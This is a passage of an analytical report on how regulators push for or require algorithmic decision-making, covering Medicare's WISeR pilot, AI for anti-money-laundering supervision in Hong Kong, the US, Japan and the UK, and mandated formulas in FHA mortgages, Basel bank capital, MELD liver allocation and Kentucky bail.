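CMS launched WISeR with a notice that it did not submit to Congress. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it before it took effect (reprinted in Congressional Record, 2026). CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that the model was voluntary. GAO replied that the model was voluntary for the vendors but largely not for doctors, who must accept one kind of review or the other. It also found that the notice moved decisions from the contractors to companies that use new technology and are paid differently, which could change the outcome of claims. GAO's task was to judge the notice by its potential effects, so it made no finding on whether the vendors were refusing valid requests.

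The decision allowed opponents to use a law that lets Congress cancel a new rule. Wyden's resolution to do so failed on 16 July, when the Senate voted 50–46 against taking it up. Every Republican who voted was against and every Democrat who voted was in favour (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026).

Opposition to WISeR extends beyond Democrats. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding it. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) called the move another sign of lawmakers' concern. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the programme running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

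EFF asked CMS for records about the programme on 29 January and sued for them in a federal court in California in March, according to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). It wanted the vendors' contracts, CMS's audits and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or made-up output. CMS has since released records including the contracts, the quality-score guide and the companies' applications, and was still releasing more in the autumn. EFF says important questions about the AI systems remain unanswered.

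One of the released documents, a plan from June 2025, lists services that CMS might add in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Some of these would need much faster decisions than a nerve stimulator does.

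## Supervisors pressing banks to adopt AI

Unlike Medicare, bank supervisors rarely pay for automated decisions, but they can press banks to adopt them through supervisory expectations. A bank has good reason to do what its supervisor says it "should" do, because the supervisor licenses it, examines it and decides how severely to treat its mistakes.

### Hong Kong asks for a plan

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has pressed them to use AI against money laundering. Banks have to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. On 9 September 2024, in a circular to the chief executive of every bank it licenses, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities* (2024), the HKMA said that banks with significant operations in Hong Kong "should give due consideration to adopting artificial intelligence"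 for this task.

Each of these banks was to study whether AI suited its money-laundering risks, then write a plan for introducing it. Its board was to approve both documents and send them to the HKMA by the end of March 2025. The HKMA also offered help, including a forum where banks could share their experience and a dedicated team to give technical guidance.

None of this obliged a bank to use AI, but it made refusing awkward. A bank can quietly ignore an ordinary recommendation, but here a bank that preferred its old system needed a study to justify keeping it and directors willing to put their names to that study. The HKMA also did not explain what a bank should submit if it decided against AI after its study. A bank that files a plan in effect sets its own deadlines, because an examiner can ask why it missed a date.

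By November 2025, 48 institutions had assessed whether AI was feasible. Over 30% had adopted it, and the HKMA expected the share to pass 80% within 12 to 24 months. These figures come from *Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the HKMA's announcement from the law firm Timothy Loh LLP. If the percentages refer to the 48 institutions, at least 15 were using AI, and the HKMA expected at least 39 to be using it by late 2027.

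It is hard to tell how much of this the HKMA caused. Some banks had adopted AI before the circular, and the 80% is a forecast, probably based on plans that banks wrote for a supervisor they knew favoured AI. "Adoption" also covers different levels of use. Some banks were replacing their old systems entirely, while others had started by using AI to detect particular risks or to decide which alerts staff should read first.

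On 22 June, the HKMA sent banks a second circular, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), telling them to keep their plans under review and report progress "when called for". It enclosed a report on what banks were doing, such as checking faces against watch lists and looking for companies that launderers use to move money. The next day it held a workshop on AI agents.

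### Fixed rules and learned patterns

A conventional monitoring system applies fixed rules to recent transactions. One rule might flag anyone who deposits more than HK$200,000 in cash in a week. A restaurant owner who banks her takings every Monday could trigger it repeatedly. The rule would miss a student who has rented his account to a gang and passes on twenty small transfers within minutes of receiving them.

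The HKMA set out its case for AI in *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?*, an annex to the first circular. A machine-learning system can consider the customer's profile, years of past transactions, links to other accounts, the results of earlier alerts and intelligence from the police. It could learn that large cash deposits are normal for a restaurant and that the student's transfers resemble those in accounts the bank has reported before. The HKMA argues that such a system is also easier to update. To add a new laundering technique to a rules-based system, staff must describe it as measurable behaviour and choose a threshold, which takes longer than retraining a model on new cases.

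Many banks told the HKMA that their main reason for using AI was the overwhelming number of false alerts, which staff must clear one by one. The HKMA reports that banks using AI turned a larger share of their alerts into suspicious transaction reports, but it gives no figures. That share alone is not enough. Suppose launderers are using 100 of a bank's 100,000 accounts.

| System | Accounts flagged | Launderers caught | False alerts | Correct alerts |
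|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2,000 | 60 | 1,940 | 3% |
| Model A | 1,000 | 70 | 930 | 7% |
| Model B | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |

Model A is better than the rules in every respect, although 93% of its alerts are still false because launderers are rare. Model B has by far the highest share of correct alerts and would save the most staff time, but it misses 60 launderers, compared with 40 for the rules. The HKMA says that banks raised their share of correct alerts without making their systems less effective. Banks can't easily check this because they seldom find out about launderers that neither system flagged.

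A report to the authorities is also only a suspicion, so a model trained on past reports learns what investigators used to find suspicious and may miss the kinds of laundering they missed.

The role left to staff varies too. The HKMA notes that the software's preliminary assessment can replace the first rounds of review that staff used to do manually. An investigator still decides which customers to report if the software only ranks alerts, but closing an alert that nobody has read is an autonomous decision, and a mistake there may never be discovered. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust the AI.

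False alerts affect customers as well as staff. A bank may delay a payment or close an account, and US law forbids it to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), US regulators clarified in September 2026 that banks may still tell a customer that a restriction relates to suspected fraud, and may ask what a transaction was for. Customers can then explain a flagged transaction if the bank asks about it.

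### Credit in enforcement decisions

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau, administers the country's anti-money-laundering law and can fine those who break it. On 7 April 2026, it proposed a rule under which a bank's effective use of AI against money laundering would count in the bank's favour when FinCEN decides whether to take action against it.

FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes between designing an anti-money-laundering programme and running it. A bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Before taking significant action over laundering controls, a federal banking supervisor would normally have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice and a chance to comment.

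In both situations the director would consider, among other factors, how useful the bank's information has been to law enforcement and whether the bank is "employing innovative tools such as artificial intelligence" that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. The rule lists "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools", as quoted in Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA AML Compliance*. Federated learning lets several banks train a shared model without handing over their customers' data. The rule also refers to "demonstrable outputs", so buying the software would not be enough.

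The proposal does not require banks to use any particular tool. A bank could keep its fixed rules and its investigators and still do well on the other factors. But the proposal could favor a bank that uses AI. If two banks each left thousands of alerts unread for a year, but had earlier led the police to a network of criminal accounts, one through an AI system and the other through experienced staff, both would get credit for useful information. The first could also claim credit for its tools. FinCEN has not said how much weight that extra credit would carry, but leniency can be valuable. In August it fined UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer rather than a bank, $125 million. The credit would matter most to banks that expect to need leniency, which are not necessarily the ones best able to run an AI system well.

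The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster reviewed the quarter's developments. FinCEN (2026) had asked for comments by 9 June. In April, three other federal agencies proposed matching rules for the banks they supervise, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, urged FinCEN to adopt a final rule that would empower banks to use AI throughout their anti-laundering programmes.

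### Lighter checks on models

A supervisor can also encourage AI by reducing the work of justifying it. American banks had long complained that their anti-laundering systems had to follow the official 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. FinCEN said in April that it shared their concern. Ten days later the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced the guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement on how it applied to those systems.

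The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes fairly demanding good practices. A bank should normally test a model before using it, compare its outputs with what later happens, and have independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get the model changed challenge it. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

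But the regulators no longer press banks to follow these practices. They expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking. An examiner can therefore object to a lack of testing only if it has led to one of these problems.

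The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out for themselves what controls these tools need. Its definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software, so a basic anti-money-laundering rule about cash deposits is probably not covered. A machine-learning model that replaces the rule is covered, but an AI agent added to read the alerts and draft the reports is not, although it is the hardest of the three to test.

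Confident banks may see this gap as one less obstacle to adoption, but cautious ones may hold back because they do not know what examiners will accept and have nothing from the regulators to cite if something goes wrong.

### Japan's risk of inaction

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) has relied mostly on persuasion. In March 2025 it published a discussion paper on the sound use of AI in finance, in which it warned firms of a "risk of inaction". By this it meant that a firm that avoids new technology may become unable to offer good services in the long run.

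Supervisors rarely talk about the risk of inaction. They usually hear about a new system when it fails, and nobody reports the fraud that a better system would have caught. Considering the risk of inaction corrects for this by treating the existing process as a choice with its own risks. The argument is strong for money-laundering controls, because victims of fraud are harmed when a bank is slow to improve them. It is weaker for a product whose main benefit is lower costs for the bank, since the bank bears most of the risk of waiting, while customers bear much of the risk of adopting the product too quickly. The argument also leaves the size of both risks unknown.

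The FSA then held a public-private forum between June and December 2025, where it asked firms what was stopping them from adopting AI, how they were using it and managing the risks, and where they needed the agency to clarify how existing rules apply. The FSA's *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026) explains that the agency used the results to update the paper. The agency still calls its analysis preliminary, and it has not asked for anything like Hong Kong's board-approved plans.

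### Testing schemes and examples in the UK

The UK's FCA encourages firms to adopt AI by helping them experiment with it. According to the trade publication FOW (2026), its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and AI tools, and its AI Live Testing lets them try a system in real-world conditions with the regulator's support and oversight. Many of the systems in Live Testing deal with ordinary customers, and MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* lists debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling among the uses.

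A firm in Live Testing can learn what worries its supervisor before its AI system reaches all its customers. However, the FCA planned only two groups of about five to ten firms each, and promised an evaluation after roughly a year. Firms that volunteer are also likely to be better prepared than most, so good results would not show that an average firm could do the same.

The FCA has no separate rules for AI, and the Mills Review, which made seven recommendations in July 2026, did not recommend any. The law firm HSF Kramer quotes the review's view that existing UK regulation offers a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system". In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman explains that the main duties of firms and their senior managers will stay the same, but expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. Within three to six months, the FCA is also to review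 its "perimeter", the boundary of the activities it regulates.

The limits of the FCA's remit matter because people can now get financial guidance from a general-purpose chatbot, which the FCA says it does not regulate. A tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably need FCA authorisation. In an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). If the FCA asked only regulated firms to be careful, some customers might go to a chatbot instead.

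On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The same day the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its testing schemes. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. Firms liked the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI but had found it hard to tell how the general rules applied, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's analysis in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

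The examples deal with the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience. They include testing a system's results across different customer groups, making someone responsible for the system and preparing for it to fail. A firm also remains responsible for AI it buys from suppliers. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted the danger of depending too heavily on those suppliers, a danger that grows if many firms choose the same one.

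The examples add no new requirements, but they work as supervisory expectations. Latham & Watkins expected more scrutiny, so it advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor examples and keep evidence of how each one compares. Hong Kong's plans work similarly, but the HKMA asks what a bank has done to adopt AI, while the FCA asks what a firm has done to control it.

Other lawyers expected tougher action. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported their warning that the FCA would use supervision and enforcement against failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. This was the lawyers' prediction, not an FCA announcement, and they have an interest in firms taking it seriously. But Rusu also said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses, which would give the regulator far more to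 investigate.

### Encouraging and restraining at once

The FCA kept encouraging AI after it began to examine the technology more closely. In November the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities. Within a week it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms and technology companies that want to offer AI agents. The FCA also plans to use agents itself and, according to Latham & Watkins, says it is becoming an "agentic regulator".

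These messages are compatible as long as they concern different decisions. A supervisor can want a bank to use AI for money-laundering alerts and still object if the bank never checks which alerts the system closes. It may even need to restrain firms to encourage adoption, since one serious failure at a careless bank could deter the others. FinCEN would combine both messages in one test by giving a bank credit for AI only if it can show results.

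Supervisors send conflicting messages when they encourage firms to adopt AI but check only those that do. If an examiner wants test results for an AI system but accepts an old set of rules or the decisions of tired staff without question, a firm's safest course is to change nothing. This will affect small firms most. The Mills Review, as HSF Kramer summarises it, warned that the fixed costs of investing in AI could favour large incumbents, and the cost of proving that a system works is also partly fixed. Supervisors could remove the bias against adopting AI by asking for the same evidence for every process, human or automated, but this would mean more work for firms that have never measured how well their staff decide.

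Vague regulatory expectations also discourage firms from adopting AI, because firms cannot tell how much checking is enough. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the FCA's October examples did little to clarify what it expects, particularly for the senior managers who may have to answer for an AI system.

British financial firms have so far adopted AI widely but limited its autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey with the FCA, found that 86% of firms were using AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report on the survey, adds that 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades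 within the next year.

The same survey gives a possible reason for supervisors to slow some firms down. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances that the systems were safe. The figures are self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the whole survey. Still, if most firms cannot examine the systems they already use, pressing them to adopt more will not by itself enable them to do so.

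## Required formulas in mortgages, bank capital, transplants and bail

The supervisors who press banks to adopt AI still let them decide whether to do so. Other public bodies have required the use of formulas, in some cases for decades. Most of these formulas are much simpler than the systems banks are now testing, but they have been in use long enough for researchers to have measured the results.

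### Mortgages

In the late 1990s, lenders could screen FHA loans with software from Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. According to GAO's *Mortgage Financing* (2006), the two systems sometimes gave contradictory results for the same borrower, and the companies would not tell the FHA how they weighted each factor. The FHA built its own scorecard, TOTAL, because of the contradictory results, and replaced both systems with it in 2004.

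Its contractor worked from FHA loans made in 1992, of which 9,867 had not led to an insurance claim and 4,818 had. It fitted a logit model, which has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a loan will end in a claim. The x's are facts such as the borrower's credit score and cash reserves and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the b's are weights estimated from the old loans. A cut-off separates "Accept" from "Refer", and in 2006 it let the FHA accept 65–70% of applications automatically.

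GAO considered the method reasonable but the data poor. The loans in the sample were 12 years old by the time lenders began using the scorecard, and newer borrowers had lower credit scores and more often had help with the down payment. The sample also included only loans that the FHA had agreed to insure, so it excluded applicants whom lenders had turned away. HUD has since updated the scorecard several times and now uses machine learning to develop it.

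Under HUD's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015), a section of the FHA handbook, the lender enters the borrower's credit report, debts, income and savings, the home's value and the proposed monthly payment. The lender must verify these figures and score the loan again if they change much, for instance if the borrower's income turns out to be more than 5% lower. If the system returns "Accept", the lender usually doesn't need to analyse the credit history.

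The lender must cancel an "Accept" and underwrite the loan manually if, for example, the borrower lost a home to foreclosure in the past three years or has business income that fell by more than 20%. The lender must also do this if the file contains information that the scorecard cannot evaluate. Lenders can therefore move a case from the algorithm to a person fairly easily, but they can't as easily move one from a person to the algorithm.

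The scores do help predict which loans will end badly. *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, an article for HUD by Hoffberg and Reeder, examined nearly 5.8 million loans approved through TOTAL since 2004, of which 7.8% ended badly. The lowest-scoring tenth of loans contained 16% of the bad ones under the first version of the scorecard, 30% under the second and 25% under the third, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the scores had no predictive value.

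Hoffberg and Reeder adjusted for unemployment, house prices and interest rates and found that loans scored with the third version were the most likely to turn out well. They argue that this makes it the best version, but the result could also mean that lenders had become more careful after the 2008 crisis. HUD cannot use its own records to check whether the scorecard refers too many good borrowers to manual underwriting, because most of the applicants it refers never get an FHA loan.

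### Removing the human underwriter

A policy change made it possible to measure what the human underwriters added. From April 2013 until August 2016, the scorecard returned "Refer" for every borrower with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. The FHA then dropped this rule and let the scorecard accept such borrowers.

Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, compared borrowers with scores below 620 with higher-scoring borrowers, whom the change did not affect. Under the old rule, someone just below the 43% line had a reason to stay there, because a slightly larger loan could mean weeks of manual underwriting. The researchers used the higher-scoring group to estimate how many loans there would have been at each level of debt if the old rule had stayed. This let them separate people who merely borrowed more from people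 who would not otherwise have had a loan.

Before the change, 8–9% of loans to low-scoring borrowers were above the line. The share reached 23% within two months and nearly 37% after five. Overall, low-scoring borrowers took out 10.3% more loans. About 5.9% of loans made before the change fell at least 90 days behind within two years, and the researchers found no sign that this rate rose more for the affected borrowers than for others.

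The FHA still took on more risk, because it was insuring more people with high debts and low credit scores. In another version of the paper, Gao and colleagues estimate that the change raised the average delinquency rate on FHA loans by 1.61%. If that is a relative increase, a rate of 5.9% would become about 6.0%. The FHA could cover the cost by raising its annual premium by 0.0182 percentage points, or about $36 a year on a $200,000 loan. Safer borrowers would then pay part of the cost of insuring riskier ones.

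The new loans went mostly to people who were already better served. Lending rose by 11% among White borrowers and 14% among higher-income borrowers, but by only 1% among Black borrowers and 4% among lower-income borrowers. The researchers attribute about a third of the racial gap to lenders' approvals and the rest to differences in demand.

They offer two explanations for the extra lending. The human underwriters' additional information may have done little to identify bad risks. Lenders may also have feared that the FHA would hold them responsible for a risky loan approved by their own staff, and worried less about one approved by the FHA's algorithm. Lending to low-scoring borrowers grew by 16% at banks and 11% at other lenders, which fits the second explanation if banks are more afraid of regulators. An official algorithm may therefore change decisions partly because it protects the people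 who use it.

In March 2019 the FHA (2019) brought back manual underwriting for some of these borrowers. By then more than 13% of its new mortgages went to people with credit scores below 620, and it said that dropping the 2013 rule had contributed to the growth in higher-risk loans. This is compatible with the study, because requiring human underwriters reduces the number of risky loans even if they are no better than the scorecard at choosing among risky borrowers.

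The content of the formula can also matter more than the automation. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) studied lenders that adopted automated systems in the mid-1990s. Freddie Mac's system applied new statistical rules, while Fannie Mae's at first automated its existing manual guidelines. Those guidelines typically capped debt payments at 36% of income, but Freddie Mac's system sometimes accepted 72%.

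After lenders adopted Freddie Mac's system, their share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points relative to lenders using Fannie Mae's, compared with an average share of 22%. House prices rose faster in areas where Freddie Mac's early users had a larger share of the market. The time between application and closing fell by only about four days. A regulator that requires an algorithm is therefore also setting lending policy, even if it sees the rule as a way to speed up paperwork.

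### Bank capital

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards that tie the capital a bank must hold to the riskiness of its loans. At first the standards assigned a fixed weight to each type of loan. Basel II, agreed in 2004, allowed a bank to use its own models instead if its supervisor approved them.

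For a loan to a company, the bank's model uses information such as the company's accounts and payment record to estimate the probability that the company will default within a year. The regulators' formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. For €100 million of loans to large companies, with two and a half years left to run and an expected loss of 45% after a default, the Basel II formula requires about €7.4 million of capital if the probability of default is 1%, and about €9.2 million if it is 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the true probability is 2% holds a fifth less capital than it should.

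Regulators intended the "use test" to deter banks from distorting these estimates. Banks do not have to use their own models to set their capital, but a bank that does must also give the models' ratings an essential role in approving loans and managing risk. It therefore cannot use one model for its supervisor and another for its lending. In theory, a bank that understated its borrowers' risk would then make bad loans and lose money. Loan officers may override a rating if the bank has defined when they can do so and monitors the results.

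In Germany, the estimates were too low anyway. German banks introduced the model-based approach in stages, so *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could use data on individual loans to compare those under the models with those still under the older rules.

In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a model predicted 10 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, for example, 15 to 20 would default. Loans made under the models also had higher default and loss rates than the other loans, although their risk weights were significantly lower.

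The 2022 paper found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. A recession can make even a model built in good faith look optimistic, but it does not explain that pattern. An earlier draft of *The limits of model-based regulation* also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the models. The banks seem to have known that these borrowers were riskier, even as they reported lower risk to their supervisors.

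The use test was supposed to prevent this difference, but it could not, because a bank can let a rating influence its lending and still set the interest rate using other information. But the study evaluated model-based regulation as a whole, so it does not show how much worse the estimates would have been without the test.

Large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones, which were less likely to have models. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which sets required capital as a share of a bank's total assets, regardless of risk. Such a rule is hard to manipulate, but it gives banks a reason to make riskier loans, since safe loans require just as much capital.

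Regulators have since restricted the models but still allow them. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms stopped banks from using their own models for some assets and introduced an "output floor". Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. A bank that would need €10 million of capital under those weights would then need at least €7.25 million, whatever its own models produced.

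In the European Union, the floor is 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030. The UK's version of the reforms takes effect in January 2027. In 2023, American regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own credit-risk models to calculate their capital requirements, but never adopted the proposal in its original form.

### Liver transplants

Before 2002, the United States grouped patients waiting for a liver into a few broad categories, based partly on a doctor's judgement of symptoms such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Time on the list counted for a lot within each category, so doctors had a reason to register patients early.

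In February 2002 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for sharing organs, began ranking most adults by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD). The score predicts how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. It uses three blood tests: bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails to clear waste; the INR, which measures how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. The calculator website Hakaru (2026) gives the original formula:

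MELD = 6.43 + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 11.2 ln(INR)

Results below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. The score runs from 6 to 40, and a higher score means higher priority. Suppose a man has these results:

| Test | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 4.0 mg/dL | 5.24 |
| INR | 1.8 | 6.58 |
| Creatinine | 1.5 mg/dL | 3.88 |
| Constant | | 6.43 |
| **Score** | | **22.13, rounded to 22** |

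If his kidneys get worse and his creatinine doubles to 3.0, his score rises to 29.

When a liver becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients by score and by distance from the donor hospital. Patients with the most urgent conditions, such as sudden liver failure, come first whatever their score. A surgeon can turn down a liver for a patient, perhaps because the organ is in poor condition, but cannot move that patient up the list. The organisations that place organs have sometimes skipped patients when they feared an organ would go to waste, and federal officials have tried to curb this.

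Fewer people died on the waiting list after the change. Early estimates of the fall ranged from a few per cent to about 15%. The formula probably explains only part of it, because surgeons also performed more transplants. New registrations also fell, because joining the list early no longer brought much advantage.

### Exceptions and corrections

The score works badly for some patients. Someone with early liver cancer may have nearly normal blood tests, yet the tumour could grow until a transplant is no longer possible. The patient's hospital can ask a national review board of transplant specialists for an exception score.

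The exceptions now follow a formula too. HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026), from the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, explains that most exception scores depend on the median score of recent transplant recipients near the donor hospital. After a six-month wait, a patient with liver cancer typically gets a score three points below that median. If the median is 28, the cancer patient gets 25 and ranks ahead of the man with 22.

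The original formula also disadvantaged women. The OPTN explains that people with less muscle have less creatinine in their blood, so a woman's kidneys can be as damaged as a man's while her test result looks better. A woman with the same bilirubin and INR as the man above and equally damaged kidneys, but a creatinine of 1.2, would score 20, two points below him. The OPTN also found that the score had become worse at predicting deaths on the waiting list.

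The OPTN added blood sodium to the calculation in 2016. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect on 13 July 2023, according to HRSA's *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect* (2023). It adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and gives women 1.33 extra points:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

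If the man and the woman both have a sodium level of 133 and an albumin level of 2.8, he now scores 25 and she scores 24. The gap between their unrounded scores has shrunk from 2.1 points to 0.9.

The revision fixed much of the problem for every woman on the list at once, but it came 21 years after the formula. A doctor who noticed the problem in 2005 could have asked for an exception for one patient but not changed the ranking for the others.

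MELD also measures only urgency. It is not designed to identify who would live longest after a transplant, and *Investigating the utility of each MELD edition in predicting liver transplant outcomes* (2026) describes as unclear how well each version predicts outcomes after transplant. Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle whether the sickest patient should always come first, a question the OPTN answered when it chose what the formula would predict.

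### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may require cash bail, which the defendant loses if they fail to appear in court. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Court staff gave each defendant points for facts such as a pending case, earlier missed court dates and previous convictions, and the total put the defendant at low, moderate or high risk. Judges were expected to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but could decide otherwise if they gave a reason.

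The law worked at first. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson cited in The Intercept (2020). But more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson said.

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* shows that even the initial success was smaller than it looked. She analysed more than a million criminal cases and found only a small increase in the number of people released from jail. Many of those released without bail would presumably have paid it and got out anyway. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial both rose, and racial disparities in detention did not change once she allowed for different trends in different parts of the state.

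The scores may still have been accurate. But accuracy hardly matters if judges ignore the scores, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Judges also have a reason to be cautious, because the public may blame them if someone they release commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out when they detain someone who would have caused no trouble. None of this shows whether the judges' own predictions were better than the scores.

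A later Kentucky programme took some of these decisions away from judges. It automatically released certain people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut the total hours arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

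### California's rejected law

A California law signed in 2018 would have gone further, but it never took effect. It would have abolished cash bail and made risk assessment the basis for many releases. Court officers would generally have released people rated low risk before they saw a judge and held those rated high risk until a hearing. Local rules would have guided the decision for people rated medium risk. Judges would have made later decisions and could have departed from the assessment.

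The law never took effect. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. Some civil-rights groups that disliked cash bail also opposed the law because they feared that the risk scores would reproduce racial bias in policing and that it would give judges more power to detain people.

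The vote is weak evidence of how the law would have worked. It suggests that a mandate needs more than evidence that the existing system is bad, since opponents of cash bail disagreed about whether a risk score was an acceptable replacement.

### How the two kinds of mandate differ

Few of these rules are purely mandates to consult or to follow. The cost of departing from the algorithm also varies widely.

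| Decision | Mandate | What it takes to depart from the output |
|---|---|---|
| FHA mortgage | Consult | After a "Refer", full manual underwriting |
| Bank loan under the use test | Consult | An override under the bank's own rules |
| Capital set by a bank's models | Follow | A change to the model or its inputs |
| Place on the liver waiting list | Follow, with exceptions | An application to the review board |
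| Kentucky bail from 2011 | Consult | A reason from the judge |
| Kentucky automatic release | Follow | Not possible for those it covers |

California's law would have been mostly a mandate to follow before the first hearing and a mandate to consult after it.

The mandates to consult an algorithm changed decisions most when it was hard to depart from its recommendation. Kentucky judges only had to give a reason, and they returned to their old habits within five years. A mortgage lender has to do weeks of extra work to approve a loan after a "Refer", and this was enough to keep many low-scoring borrowers below the 43% line.

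Mandates to follow a formula had larger and more direct effects than mandates to consult one. The closest comparison comes from Kentucky, which applied both kinds to bail. Automatic release greatly reduced detention, while requiring judges to consult a score had a small effect that faded. The comparison is imperfect because automatic release covered only low-level cases, in which judges may have had less reason to object.

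People who have to follow a formula, though, have more reason to influence its inputs. The German banks supplied their own estimates of risk and gained from low ones. A transplant team cannot easily alter a blood test, so it has to argue for an exception instead, and specialists from other hospitals can examine that request. Requiring people to follow a formula is therefore safer when the inputs are facts that someone else can check.

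## How algorithms compare with people on accuracy and consistency

A rule that makes people follow a formula is easier to defend if the formula leads to better decisions than they would make themselves. Psychologists have compared the two for more than 70 years, and formulas have usually done at least as well as people.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The predictions included which prisoners would break parole and which students would do well. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

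Meehl distinguished between collecting information and combining it. A loan officer may be good at noticing that an applicant is vague about his income but bad at weighing that against eight years of punctual repayments. A formula can take the officer's impression as an input and do the weighing, so its advantage is mostly in combining information.

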